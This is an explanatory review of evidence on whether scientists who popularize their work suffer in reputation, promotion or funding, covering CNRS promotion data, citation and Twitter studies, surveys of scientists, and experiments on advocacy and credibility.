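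In *Are Productive Scientists More Willing to Engage With the Public?*, Bao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 5,208 scientists at 30 American land-grant universities and found that the more productive ones were slightly more willing to take part in public scholarship. Because the survey asked about willingness, journalists' preferences can't explain the result. It is evidence against the idea that weak researchers are the ones looking for an audience, although stated willingness is a poor guide to what people actually do.

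Popularizing could instead lead to better research. Jensen and colleagues suggest that explaining work to outsiders gives scientists new contacts and ideas, but they think this can't be the main explanation. They also consider personality. About 20 percent of the CNRS sample popularized, taught and worked with industry, compared with the 14 percent they would have expected if the three activities were unrelated. This group had better publication records than everyone else (0.75 against 0.70). If every hour of outreach replaced an hour of research, people who did all three should have had the worst records. Apparently, energetic people do more of everything. This makes it even harder to work out how much popularizing reduces a scientist's output, because an energetic scientist who gives talks might have published even more without them.

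None of this makes the stereotype accurate, because a colleague guessing whether a popularizer is a good researcher needs to know only the correlation, not its cause.

### Promotions

The CNRS files also contain one of the few direct tests of the penalty claim. Over the same three years, 586 scientists in the sample applied for promotion from researcher to research director, the senior grade, and 179 of them succeeded, or 31 percent. Jensen and colleagues estimated how popularizing changed the odds for candidates with the same h-index, age, sex and field, and the same involvement in teaching and industry. Holding the h-index constant is what makes this a test of a penalty. (For engineers they used the number of papers, which predicted promotion better.)

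The logistic coefficient for popularization was 0.4, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. This corresponds to multiplying the odds of promotion by e^0.4, or about 1.5, which would raise a candidate's chance from 31 percent to 40 percent. Each extra point of h-index had a coefficient of 0.13, so popularizing raised the odds about as much as three more points.

This estimate is very uncertain. A coefficient of 0.4 with a p-value in that range has a standard error between 0.20 and 0.24. With the larger figure, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about –0.07 to 0.87, so the candidate's true chance could be anywhere from 29 to 51 percent. The data therefore don't establish that popularizing helped, but they make a large penalty unlikely. If committees had cut popularizers' chances from 31 percent to 25, the estimate would be nearly three standard errors too high. The data can't rule out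 a penalty of a percentage point or two.

The average may hide differences between fields. In the life sciences popularizing had a coefficient of 0.91, enough to raise a 31 percent chance to 52. This was the only statistically significant effect among the five fields, but with that many tests there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. In earth sciences and astrophysics the coefficient was –0.82, which would reduce a 31 percent chance to 16. That estimate is probably based on only about sixty candidates and is far from significant. Still, this department includes the astronomers, and a real penalty of that size would be serious. It would also be strange, because 64 percent of the department's scientists popularized, more than in any other natural science, so committees would have been punishing what most of their colleagues did.

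Another problem is that the activities and the promotions come from the same three years. A scientist who became a director in 2004 and gave her first public lecture in 2005, because directors get invitations, would count as a popularizer who won promotion. Such cases would raise the estimate and could hide a small penalty. Jensen and colleagues found that popularizing had no significant effect on the next promotion, to a higher grade of director, which 67 of 376 candidates won.

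A penalty should also be visible when popularizers are compared with colleagues of the same rank. Suppose committees promoted most scientists at an h-index of 15 but made popularizers wait until 18. Popularizers with an h-index of 16 or 17 would remain in the lower rank and raise the popularizers' average there, while every popularizer in the upper rank would have at least 18. Popularizers would then have better records than their colleagues in both ranks. At the CNRS they did not, which is a further reason to doubt that there was a general penalty.

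Scientists who appeared in the press had better records than others of their rank, probably only because journalists prefer eminent scientists. But the same pattern would appear if promotion committees demanded more from scientists whose names were in the newspapers. Jensen and colleagues didn't break promotions down by type of popularization, so a school talk and a television interview count the same in their result, and they didn't separately test the kind of visibility that colleagues would most resent.

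The promotion committees may have barely noticed candidates' outreach. Candidates for director had nine lines on the application form to describe twenty years of it. In 2005 the head of the CNRS had written to its scientists to insist that evaluations give popularization as much weight as research, but the promotion results suggest that this had little effect. Jensen and colleagues concluded that scientists were not punished for popularizing and were hardly rewarded for it.

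French promotions also differ from American tenure decisions. CNRS researchers are permanent civil servants from early in their careers, so a candidate who fails keeps her job and can apply again, whereas a Harvard committee in 1967 could end an appointment. The sample includes only researchers who applied, so the success rate wouldn't show whether popularizers held back until their case was overwhelming, or gave up. Later studies, including the large ones from 2025, count citations and media appearances but don't cover promotions, grants or honours, so the evidence on careers still depends heavily on the 586 French candidates.

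### The missing celebrities

The biggest limitation of the CNRS study is its definition of an active popularizer, which covers both a chemist who spoke to one class of schoolchildren in three years and one who spoke on the radio every week. The most active 5 percent of scientists did half of all the popularizing, and in the life and physical sciences only 2 percent had ten or more actions in three years, or about one every four months. Ten actions in three years would typically bring far less public exposure than Carl Sagan got from *Cosmos*. If colleagues think less of scientists only once they become famous, the effect would hardly change the French averages.

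In Jensen's longer study, popularizing was unevenly spread. Over six years, 41.5 percent of scientists never did any and 8 percent did some every year. If everybody had the same 30 percent chance of popularizing in a given year, the share who never did would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or 12 percent. So some scientists popularize habitually, some habitually abstain, and others do it occasionally. A three-year window groups the habitual popularizers with the occasional ones. Jensen suspected that there were also two groups among the active: young directors whose careers gain from prestigious media work, and older researchers stuck at the lower rank who do outreach for other rewards. If he was right, the stereotype fits some scientists even though it doesn't show up in the averages.

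Data on scientists with large audiences are scarce. The closest available are probably in *Scientists Popularizing Science* (Sugimoto, Thelwall and colleagues, 2013), which studied the speakers in 1,202 TED talks. Only 206 of the 998 individual speakers were academics with doctorates. Of these academics, 77 percent had a citation impact above the average for their specialities, and their papers together had more than three times the world average citation impact. Among those whose rank was known, 73 percent were full professors and only five people were assistant professors. TED's organisers may prefer established academics, or assistant professors may fear that giving a talk would harm their careers.

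Sugimoto and colleagues also checked whether citations changed after a talk. Yearly citations stayed roughly flat for speakers from 2008 and 2009. For the 18 speakers from 2007, they roughly doubled in four years, but they had been rising before the talk. Sugimoto and colleagues suggest that TED may do nothing for a scientist's standing, or that the publicity helps about as much as peers' suspicion of it hurts. The counts show no sign of a collapse, but they include citations to papers the speakers had written years earlier, which would continue even if the speakers had stopped doing research on the day of the talk. Citation counts also would not reveal failed grant applications like those of the pseudonymous Roger Smith, whose troubles began after he gave a TED talk.

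### Twitter followers and citations

Social media made visibility easier to count, and researchers soon began comparing it with citations. Liang and colleagues (2014), in *Building Buzz*, surveyed 241 highly cited nanoscientists at leading American institutions. Those who talked to reporters had higher h-indices, as did those whose work others mentioned on Twitter. The link between talking to reporters and a high h-index was stronger for scientists who got mentions on Twitter. Dominique Brossard, a co-author, told UW–Madison that scientists who do both are more likely to be cited than those who do only one.

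Liang and colleagues expected nearly any kind of public communication to go with a higher h-index, but blogging and talking with people outside science did not, according to Social Science Space's *Building Buzz Really Is a Good Career Move* (2014). The division resembles the one at the CNRS, since scientists can start a blog on their own but need someone else to find their work worth an interview or a tweet. The article's title is therefore too hopeful, because contacting reporters won't necessarily give a nanoscientist the h-index of colleagues whom reporters seek out. All 241 scientists in the sample were also highly cited already, so it includes nobody whom colleagues could call a failed researcher.

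A far larger study, *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, October 2025), matched 477,000 scientists on Twitter to their publications. On average, those with few followers had about five times as many citations as other scientists in the same field and cohort, and those with the most followers had about fifteen times as many.

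These ratios are suspiciously large, so they are weaker evidence against the performance claim than they appear. At the CNRS, popularizers in the life sciences were ahead by only 8 percent. The difference comes mostly from whom the researchers compared. Yang and colleagues took their baseline from a database of everyone who has written a paper, and many of those people will have written one or two as students and then left science. To find the tweeting scientists, they looked for accounts that had promoted a paper by an author with a matching name. Someone with eighty papers has many more chances to be matched this way than someone with one. Their main analysis covered the matched scientists whose first papers dated from 1980 to 2020, about 386,000 people. It shows that people who tweet about their papers tend to be established researchers, but not that they are five times better than colleagues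 in the same department who don't tweet.

The rise from five to fifteen is more informative because it compares tweeting scientists with one another. If scientists with big followings tended to have thin records, the ratio should fall as followers increase. But average citations depend heavily on a few very highly cited scientists, and a Nobel laureate will attract followers without much effort.

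Smaller studies with tighter comparison groups find more believable gaps. In *The Association Between Professional Accounts on Social Networks Twitter and ResearchGate*, anaesthesia researchers with an active Twitter account had a median h-index of 12 for 2016–2020, compared with 8 for those without. *#OrthoTwitter* reports that orthopaedic surgeons' follower counts and h-indexes had a correlation of 0.31 for first authors and 0.44 for senior authors. The correlation for first authors is weak enough that many with large followings could still have low h-indexes.

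Twitter followers are also a doubtful measure of public visibility. *A critical evaluation of science outreach via social media* distinguishes outreach to the public from "inreach" to other scientists, and says that discussions of social media confuse the two. An orthopaedic surgeon whose followers are mostly orthopaedic surgeons is well known to her peers but lacks the public audience that Sagan had. Yang and colleagues found that about 44 percent of the accounts that retweeted scientists belonged to members of the public and about 25 percent to other scientists. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* reports that tweets brought papers many more downloads but no measurable gain in citations.

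### The Kardashian index

The genomics researcher Neil Hall (2014), in *The Kardashian index*, turned suspicion of popular scientists into a formula. He worried that some scientists, like the television personality Kim Kardashian, were famous mainly for being famous. He picked 40 scientists on Twitter, plotted their followers against their citations, and fitted a curve:

F = 43.3 × C^0.32

The Kardashian index is a scientist's actual number of Twitter followers divided by the number expected from her citations. A scientist with 1,000 citations is expected to have about 395 followers, so if she has 3,950, her index is 10. Neil Hall proposed that anyone with an index above 5 was a "Science Kardashian" who should get off Twitter and write papers.

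He described the exercise as "just a bit of fun" and admitted that his sample was only "randomish". The joke is still good evidence that readers already suspected popular scientists of having weak publication records, since it wouldn't work otherwise. His data gave that suspicion little support. Scientists with more citations tended to have more followers, which he wrote was a relief. He also noted that 11 of the 14 women in his sample had fewer followers than the curve predicted, and only one had far more.

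Taken seriously, the index has a worse defect than its small sample, because a scientist with a strong record can also get a high score. The formula predicts about 825 followers for a scientist with 10,000 citations, so one with 8,250 followers scores 10, the same as a scientist with 1,000 citations and 3,950 followers. The index treats popularity beyond what citations predict as undeserved, but it may come from writing well or studying a popular subject such as dinosaurs. The predicted follower counts also become outdated quickly. The scientists' accounts that Yang and colleagues examined had an average of 1,983 followers, enough for the index to classify a scientist with 1,000 citations as a "Kardashian."

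The expected number of followers rises so slowly with citations that a scientist whose following stayed the same would need nearly nine times as many citations to lower her score from 10 to 5. Losing half her followers would lower it by the same amount.

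## What scientists report about their colleagues' reactions

Researchers have also surveyed and interviewed scientists, because publication records don't show what colleagues think of a scientist who is in the public eye. In a large British survey, one in five scientists believed that those who engage the public lose respect among their peers. In interviews, scientists who do a lot of outreach mostly describe colleagues who ignore it or call it a distraction. A few well-known popularizers think publicity ruined their chances of getting grants, but applicants seldom know why they were rejected.

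### How many scientists expect disapproval?

The one-in-five figure comes from an autumn 2005 survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which published the results in 2006. According to the data report, People Science & Policy's *Factors Affecting Science Communication* (2006), 52 percent of the researchers invited at 50 participating British universities and colleges replied, giving 1,485 valid responses. With that many responses, chance could move a figure of 20 percent by about two points either way. The missing replies are a bigger worry, because researchers with no interest in outreach were probably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

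Respondents were guessing at other people's opinions, so the share of scientists who think less of popularizers could be far below or far above 20 percent. One professor who openly mocks television appearances could lead everyone in a department of twenty to report that popularizers lose respect. In another department, nineteen people might privately look down on popularizers but never mention it, leaving the twentieth with the impression that nobody minds.

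In the same survey, respondents also reported whether researchers in their own department generally supported those who took part in public engagement. Before weighting, 750 answered yes and 347 no, so nearly a third of those with a definite opinion thought their department unsupportive. These answers don't show whether the unsupportive departments were hostile or merely uninterested.

Some scientists expect publicity to improve their standing. Islam's *Media for Academic Scientists* describes a survey of 508 biologists, civil engineers, geographers and public health professors at American universities. Almost half of the assistant professors named respect from peers as a potential benefit of dealing with the media, compared with 30 percent of associate professors and 18 percent of full professors. This suggests that the belief that publicity harms junior careers is not universal in American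 science.

The results don't show how many academics expected to lose respect, because the published questions about reputation covered only gains. A full professor who didn't name respect as a benefit might have expected publicity to harm her or to make no difference. Islam suggests that senior academics may feel they have already earned enough respect. Assistant professors also worried more about what could go wrong, with 55 percent fearing a mistake on the record, compared with 27 percent of full professors. Junior academics may see more to gain and more to lose because fewer colleagues know their research.

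Howell, Nepper and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement present and future*, found no such difference by seniority when they compared 480 graduate students with 372 faculty members at one American university. Both groups rated their agreement with the statement "using social media negatively impacts my reputation as a scientist" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The students averaged 2.46 and the faculty 2.54, both between disagreement and neutrality, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The statement didn't specify whether the reputation was among colleagues or the public, and people who rarely used social media for science could only guess at the effect.

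The two groups differed more over whether scientists should avoid controversial topics on social media. Both groups rejected the idea, but the students did so more strongly (1.58 against 2.23). Younger scientists may therefore be more tolerant of colleagues who speak up in public disputes. However, only 11 percent of the graduate students who received the survey completed it, and those who did may have been the keenest on public engagement.

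### Gender and field

If colleagues think less of scientists who do outreach, women may be affected more because they do more of it. Ecklund, James and Lincoln (2012), in *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, interviewed 97 scientists from leading American graduate departments, from students to tenured professors. Of the women, 72 percent did some outreach, compared with 43 percent of the men. The gap was widest in biology, where 69 percent of women and 32 percent of men did some.

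Much of this outreach would hardly make a scientist well known. Work with schoolchildren was the most common kind, and only about a fifth of the respondents did anything for a general audience, such as giving public lectures or writing popular books. The gap between women and men is also not this large everywhere. Burchell (2015) reviewed about eighty studies and reports in *Factors affecting public engagement by researchers* and concluded that women in Britain may take part slightly more than men. These figures don't show whether colleagues judge a woman more harshly than a man for the same television series.

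Scientists from ethnic minorities may have less choice about becoming visible. Raychelle Burks, a Black chemist and then an assistant professor, joked to Scientific American that journalists seemed to find her by Googling "minority scientist". The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz said some minority academics face so much pressure from their institutions to communicate that it amounts to an additional job. If colleagues do hold publicity against a scientist, these scientists are risking their standing for their institution's benefit.

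Differences between fields are harder to establish. In interviews by Ecklund and colleagues, biologists and physicists reported similar rates of outreach, but physicists seemed more inclined to regard it as necessary for funding. One associate professor of physics thought her field had grown complacent about justifying itself during the Cold War, when money was plentiful. Burchell found that British researchers in the arts and humanities felt much better rewarded for engaging the public than those in other disciplines. His finding is some evidence that customs vary, but it doesn't test Diamond's view that biologists tolerate popularizers better than chemists and astronomers do.

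### What outgoing scientists hear from colleagues

An assistant professor of biology told Ecklund and colleagues that "people look down on the popularizer", which she considered a big mistake. Another interviewee, a graduate student in physics, wanted to teach at a community college and saw this as a form of outreach. He had decided to keep quiet about his plans until he finished his doctorate, because he believed that mentors withhold time and resources from students who don't want to become university professors. But his fear was mostly about leaving research, which a supervisor might resent whether or not the student was known to the public.

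The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, whom Caplan quotes, said the "snotty term" for what happens to popularizers is getting "Saganized". He admitted that popular writing takes a lot of time, but pointed out that most of his colleagues spend a lot of theirs on committees and on editing journals, which nobody seems to take as a sign that a scientist has given up research.

For *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, AbiGhannam and Dudo interviewed 13 winners and finalists of an American award for public engagement by early-career scientists. Most had heard colleagues call their outreach a "waste of time" or a "distraction". Yet when the department needed someone to talk to the public, the same colleagues passed the job to them. One scientist, called Thomas in the study, found this annoying because people didn't understand how long the work took. His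 department evidently wanted the outreach done but didn't count it as part of his job.

More publicity sometimes made colleagues friendlier. Eli's colleagues ignored his outreach until it made national news. Zara's colleagues took no interest in her local projects but appreciated the national ones, which made their institution more visible. If colleagues had disliked visibility itself, we would expect them to have preferred the local projects.

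AbiGhannam and Dudo also surveyed the award's 221 other applicants, and 71 replied. They tended to disagree that scientists in their fields disapproved of public engagement, though they also thought that most of those scientists did none. They seem to have regarded their colleagues as uninterested rather than hostile. But people who apply for a public engagement prize have kept at it long enough to have work to show, so neither sample would include scientists who stopped after an early bad experience, such as a humiliating performance review.

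### Working harder and saying less

Eight of the 13 interviewees continued their outreach despite the pressure, and some of them produced more research than they thought they would otherwise need so that nobody would take them for "soft" scientists. Carter said that once colleagues see high-quality, defensible research, "you could do whatever you want". Mason did his outreach in the summer, when he wasn't teaching and could describe it as his free time.

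This complicates the finding that popularizers publish slightly more than their colleagues. Bentley and Kyvik's survey of 13 countries, as Scientific American reports it, also found that academics who wrote popular articles worked an average of 49.3 hours a week, against 47.8 for most of their peers. The extra hour and a half may only mean that energetic people do more of everything. But if some popularizers work longer because they expect colleagues to doubt them, that prejudice partly explains their better records, even though the records seem to be evidence against it. A scientist who must publish twelve papers to get the respect that a colleague who doesn't popularize gets for ten is penalized, even if both are promoted. The French promotion results, which compared candidates with the same h-index, make a large penalty of this kind unlikely at the CNRS.

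Other interviewees hid what they did, or told only the colleagues they expected to approve. Eric couldn't tell who would approve, and he suspected that he sometimes said too little and sometimes too much. Secrecy may not be common, since the 71 applicants in the survey said they were very likely to tell colleagues about their outreach. But scientists who keep quiet help to preserve the stereotype. If the best researcher in a department never mentions her public lectures, her colleagues will go on thinking that good researchers don't give them.

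Three of the 13 had moved to institutions devoted only to teaching or only to research, and two had found jobs that included outreach. Eli chose a teaching institution that he thought would expect four or five articles a year from him rather than ten. He had some sympathy with the more demanding universities, and compared himself to Michael Jordan. He thought the Chicago Bulls would be unhappy if Jordan spent half his time explaining basketball instead of practising. A study of tenure decisions at leading universities would miss what Eli gave up, because he never sought tenure at one.

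### Rejected grants

Martinez-Conde began asking other neuroscientists about their experiences after her chair complained about her popular writing in an annual review. In twelve months she had published 13 academic papers and 29 popular articles. According to AbiGhannam and Dudo, she suspected she would have had a better review if she had left the popular articles off her record.

The neuroscientists Martinez-Conde approached all took part in prestigious forms of science communication. In general, they reported that this neither helped nor hurt their careers overall. AbiGhannam and Dudo note that this agrees with a 2013 article by the communication researcher Hans Peter Peters, who had studied scientists' contacts with the media in several countries. But a few of Martinez-Conde's respondents described severe penalties, including rejected grants and lost nominations for tenure and prestigious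 titles.

She then widened the inquiry with Stephen Macknik and Devin Powell. For Scientific American, they contacted 190 scientists who were sought-after speakers, influential bloggers or best-selling authors, and 81 replied. Many said outreach had helped their careers, others reported a mixture of good and bad effects, and some saw mostly bad ones. The article doesn't give a count for each group, and even exact counts would mean little because 109 scientists didn't reply. If 8 of the 81 had suffered serious harm, for example, the rate among all 190 could be anywhere from 4 percent, if none of the others had, to 62 percent, if all of them had. The replies could overstate or understate the harm, because scientists with a grievance had a reason to reply and those still applying for grants had a reason not to.

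The survey also covered only active scientists who had become visible, so it would have missed anyone whom publicity had driven out of research.

Roger Smith, the pseudonymous scientist whose grant reviewers called his work "overexposed", gave the most alarming account. He is probably the researcher who told Martinez-Conde about 25 rejections. The blog post *The “Carl Sagan effect”* reproduces a passage in which that researcher said his troubles began with one widely covered paper, after which everything was "suddenly completely changed".

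Twenty-five rejections in a row are unlikely to be ordinary bad luck. If each application had a 20 percent chance of success and the results were independent, the probability of 25 consecutive failures would be 0.8^25, or about 0.4 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it would be about 7 percent. But the results were probably not independent. Scientists often send versions of the same idea to several funders, and if the idea has a flaw, most of them will find it. This scientist may also have become more ambitious after his big discovery and begun asking for larger grants in more competitive programmes.

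Reviewers' comments about publicity are better evidence than the number of rejections. For example, official feedback on one of Macknik's applications to the US National Institutes of Health said that his science communication was excessive. But a reviewer may mention publicity in passing and mark the proposal down for its methods, or dislike the publicity and write only about the methods. The applicant can't see the reasoning behind his score or know what score he would have received if nobody had heard of him.

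Memory can also make the connection seem clearer than it was. A scientist who becomes famous and then loses three grants in the same year can easily blame his fame, particularly if he knows what happened to Sagan, and may forget his earlier rejections. By contrast, few scientists who win a grant wonder whether publicity helped them. Funding agencies could get much better evidence by comparing the scores of visible and less visible applicants with similar records, but they would need a great many applications to detect a modest penalty.

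Whatever the cause of the rejections, Smith acted on his own explanation: he closed his laboratory to the press and stopped communicating with the public.

### Waiting for tenure

Some successful popularizers warned junior scientists against following them, though Martinez-Conde, Macknik and Powell had expected them to encourage it. Kahneman thought an assistant professor with popular books probably wouldn't get tenure. He told Scientific American that at research universities "you're supposed to do research until you get tenure and quite a bit later". The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert, author of *Stumbling on Happiness*, already had tenure when he began writing for the public in 2000, and he wouldn't advise untenured professors to do it.

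Both men know how senior academics talk about junior ones, so their advice deserves some weight, but neither had tried becoming visible early. Gilbert waited and did very well, but he might have done well without waiting. The scientists best placed to judge are those who became visible early and then came up for tenure. Some, like Sean Carroll, were turned down, while others found that their universities were pleased. The biologist Jaap de Roode told Scientific American that when he described his outreach at his midterm review at Emory University, he learned that it was "a very positive thing" for him and the university.

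Many scientists do outreach before they have tenure, at least the less conspicuous kinds. Ecklund and colleagues found that 71 percent of the tenure-track faculty they interviewed did some, as did 69 percent of the tenured faculty. Only a third of the postdoctoral researchers did, although the samples were too small to establish a difference between ranks. Interviews for the Royal Society project suggest another reason for holding back. According to People Science & Policy, ambitious young researchers concentrated on publishing, or felt they needed more experience before they talked to people outside their research community.

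An assistant professor who puts off a popular book for four years may save her career, and she loses little even if Kahneman is wrong. Science as a whole loses more when scientists wait. Martinez-Conde and her co-authors point out that if only senior scientists speak in public, fewer of the speakers will be women or members of minorities, because these groups are less common in senior positions.

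### Do scientists overestimate the disapproval?

Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject an attitude but believe that most of the others hold it. This could easily happen with popularization. In a department of twenty, for example, three people might think television is for failed researchers and say so at lunch, while the other seventeen don't mind but never mention it. A new assistant professor who hears only the three hostile opinions might then turn down an invitation to appear on television. The next person to arrive would find a department where no good scientist appears on television.

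The assistant professor of biology who said that "people look down on the popularizer" may have been in this position, since she rejected that attitude herself. But some scientists do feel this contempt, rather than only believing that their colleagues do. Ecklund and colleagues report that other respondents denounced Sagan, even as several wished for a new figurehead to lead outreach across the country.

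In the British survey, People Science & Policy asked researchers how much time they would like to spend engaging the public. Of those who answered, 695 wanted more, 627 wanted about the same, and only 28 wanted less, which suggests that the profession did not despise outreach. Yet nearly a third of those with a definite opinion called their own department unsupportive. The comparison is rough, but some of them may have misjudged colleagues who felt much as they did.

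The comparison is loose, though, because a physicist who would like to give more school talks might still think less of a colleague who is on television every week. Scientists can also like outreach without giving it priority. More than half of respondents considered engaging the public less important than the rest of their work, and a department full of such people might well seem unsupportive to a colleague who wanted time off for it.

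Ho, Goh and Chuah (2022), in *Perceived behavioral control as a moderator*, surveyed 706 scientists in Singapore in 2018 and found strong approval of outreach alongside considerable worry about critics. On a five-point scale running from bad and unenjoyable to good and enjoyable, the scientists gave communicating their own findings to the public an average rating of 4.10. They gave an average rating of 3.77 to the importance of considerations such as critical reactions from supervisors and other scientists in their field. The difference between the two averages isn't meaningful, because the first measures approval and the second measures how much weight scientists give to criticism. Scientists who enjoy outreach may still be right that their supervisors would object to it.

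A proper test would ask the same scientists whether they would think less of a colleague with a television series and whether they think most of their colleagues would. If 10 percent said yes to the first question and 50 percent to the second, either the scientists were overestimating their colleagues' disapproval or many of them were hiding their own. Anonymous answers would help distinguish these explanations, but not completely, since people can hide a prejudice from themselves.

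In Singapore, worry about colleagues doesn't seem to have had much effect on scientists' willingness to engage the public. Once Ho and colleagues took other factors into account, scientists who gave more weight to critical reactions were no less willing. Those who enjoyed communicating, felt a duty to do it or were confident they could do it well were more willing. These are answers to a questionnaire, however, and a scientist who says she would talk to a journalist may decline when asked.

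Attitudes may also have changed faster than scientists' beliefs about them. In 2025 Caplan still presented contempt for popularizers as a general failing of American science. As evidence he retold Sagan's story and quoted Carroll's warning that people look suspiciously at a scientist with "too high of a public profile". But the academy rejected Sagan in 1992, and Carroll was already warning scientists about popular work in 2011. A young scientist who hears these stories today learns what some colleagues thought more than a decade ago. The surveys are of limited use in correcting that impression, because the British scientists answered in 2005 and the Singaporean ones in 2018.

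A scientist might have reason to be careful about popularizing even if she knew that few of her colleagues disapproved. Suppose 15 percent of scientists would hold a television series against a grant applicant, and three randomly chosen scientists review each application. The chance that at least one of the three would hold it against her is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. Where money is short and a single poor score can sink a proposal, she may be turned down even though most scientists don't object to her series.

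## Experiments on publicity, advocacy and credibility

In experiments, researchers can vary a scientist's publicity and keep everything else the same. This can help them test whether publicity brings citations or affects how applicants are judged, which publication records and applicants' own experiences can't establish. The studies of citations suggest that publicity usually adds few. In the studies of credibility, the public mostly tolerated scientists who recommended policies but thought less of those who displayed political views opposed to their own. Nearly all the raters were members of the public, though, whereas the Sagan effect concerns a scientist's standing among colleagues.

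### Does publicity bring citations?

Papers that receive press coverage get more citations than papers that don't. Orduña-Malea and Costas (2023), in *A scientometric-inspired framework to analyze EurekAlert! press releases*, describe two possible explanations. The publicity hypothesis is that the coverage itself brings citations, while the earmark hypothesis is that journalists pick outstanding papers that other scientists would have cited anyway. If the publicity hypothesis is right, visible scientists' citation records make their research look better than it is. Orduña-Malea and Costas think nobody has yet established what causes the difference.

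Researchers used a newspaper strike to test whether press coverage itself brings a paper more citations or journalists simply pick papers that would be cited anyway. For twelve weeks in 1978 the *New York Times* printed a limited edition but did not sell it to the public. Its journalists kept choosing medical papers to write about, but hardly anyone could read the stories. If the journalists were merely good at spotting important papers, the ones they chose during the strike should have collected extra citations as usual.

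Antonoyiannakis (2021), in *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?*, describes what Phillips and colleagues found when they made this comparison in 1991. In normal times, *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *Times* covered received more citations than similar articles in each of the ten years after publication, with the greatest advantage in the first year. Articles that the *Times* covered during the strike received no more citations than the control group.

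This is good but limited evidence for the publicity hypothesis. The journal is a weekly, so the strike affected only about twelve issues, and a real advantage could easily go undetected in so few articles. The journalists may also have chosen articles differently when they knew nobody would buy the paper.

Physicists have made a similar comparison with the arXiv, the online archive where they post papers before publication. The archive sends out a daily list of new papers, and some authors time their submissions to land at the top. According to Antonoyiannakis, Dietrich found that papers near the top of the astrophysics list received more citations, even when they had landed there by accident. Those papers gained less than the ones deliberately timed, presumably because authors make that effort for their best work. Ginsparg and Haque later confirmed this in astrophysics and found the same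 in theoretical particle physics.

Antonoyiannakis himself studied papers that *Physical Review Letters* published from 2008 to 2012. Editors there and at other journals draw attention to selected papers in several ways, and he used regression to estimate how many extra citations went with each:

| Kind of publicity | Papers | Extra citations after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary by an outside expert | 354 | 58.0 |
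| Short summary in *Nature* | 91 | 39.0 |
| Place on the editors' list of suggestions | 1,232 | 20.9 |
| Journal cover | 246 | 9.7 (could be chance) |
| News story for non-physicists | 203 | 4.1 (could be chance) |

Being on the cover is the closest to random publicity, because the editors choose the cover mainly for a beautiful figure. Cover papers had a small advantage that was statistically significant from the third to the fifth year but not afterwards. A paper that received an expert commentary had usually passed three more rounds of scrutiny after acceptance, so its 58 extra citations mostly reflect the editors' good judgment. News stories, the closest thing in the table to popularization, made little or no difference.

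These results don't necessarily conflict with the strike study. A story in the *New York Times* may have told many doctors about a paper they would otherwise have missed, whereas physicists presumably knew about most of these papers already. Tweets seem to resemble the physics news stories, since the controlled experiment on Twitter promotion found no measurable gain in citations.

### How much could publicity inflate a record?

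Extra citations raise a scientist's total directly, but publicity for a single paper can raise the h-index by at most one point, however many citations the paper gains. Suppose Hall, the geologist with the television series, has an h-index of 15. To reach 17, she would need 17 papers with at least 17 citations each. If publicity had lifted only one of them, the other 16 would have given her an h-index of 16 before the publicity. If the publicized paper was already among her most cited, as it probably was, the extra citations might not change her h-index at all.

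At the CNRS, life scientists who popularized were ahead by about one point after twenty years. Publicity could explain that gap only if it had lifted about one paper per scientist over the threshold. This seems unlikely, because many of them had only given a public lecture or visited a school, which would hardly draw other biologists' attention to a particular paper.

Inflated citation records would not have hidden a penalty in the French promotions either. If publicity had raised the popularizers' h-indexes, a fair committee would have preferred colleagues who reached the same h-index without it, and so would have looked biased against popularizers. The popularizers did at least as well as their colleagues, so correcting for inflated citations would make a penalty less likely.

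### Scientists who recommend policies

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on advocacy. They asked Americans to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* They wrote posts with six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, and measured how credible readers thought Wilson was.

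Among the 1,235 respondents, Wilson lost no credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. He lost some only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to speak without considering the repercussions, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

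The results rule out a collapse in Wilson's credibility, but the experiment could easily have missed a small decline. If the groups were equal in size, about 206 people read each post, which gives only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

Kotcher's group then tested whether controversy explained the nuclear result. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by the same Dr. Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the danger, in another he also called for a law to warn the public about it, and in a third he called for regulation.

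The flu articles had the clearest result. When Wilson wanted compulsory annual flu shots, his credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with the article that only gave information. When he wanted signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, it did not fall. Readers also considered his proposed climate regulation controversial, but it did not lower his credibility, and regulation to deal with severe weather raised it by 0.26 points. So controversy alone isn't enough to lower credibility, though it may be necessary. Compulsory flu shots were the most controversial proposal, which may be why they lowered his credibility, but they were also the only one that would have required every reader to get an injection.

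A Dutch experiment found that readers considered a fictional professor more credible when he advocated action. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article about how paved gardens affect the climate. Half read a neutral version. The others read one in which the professor told everyone to get rid of their garden tiles and said he had removed his own. The researchers had expected no difference in credibility. Those who read the advocacy version were no more likely than the others to feel that the article called on them to act.

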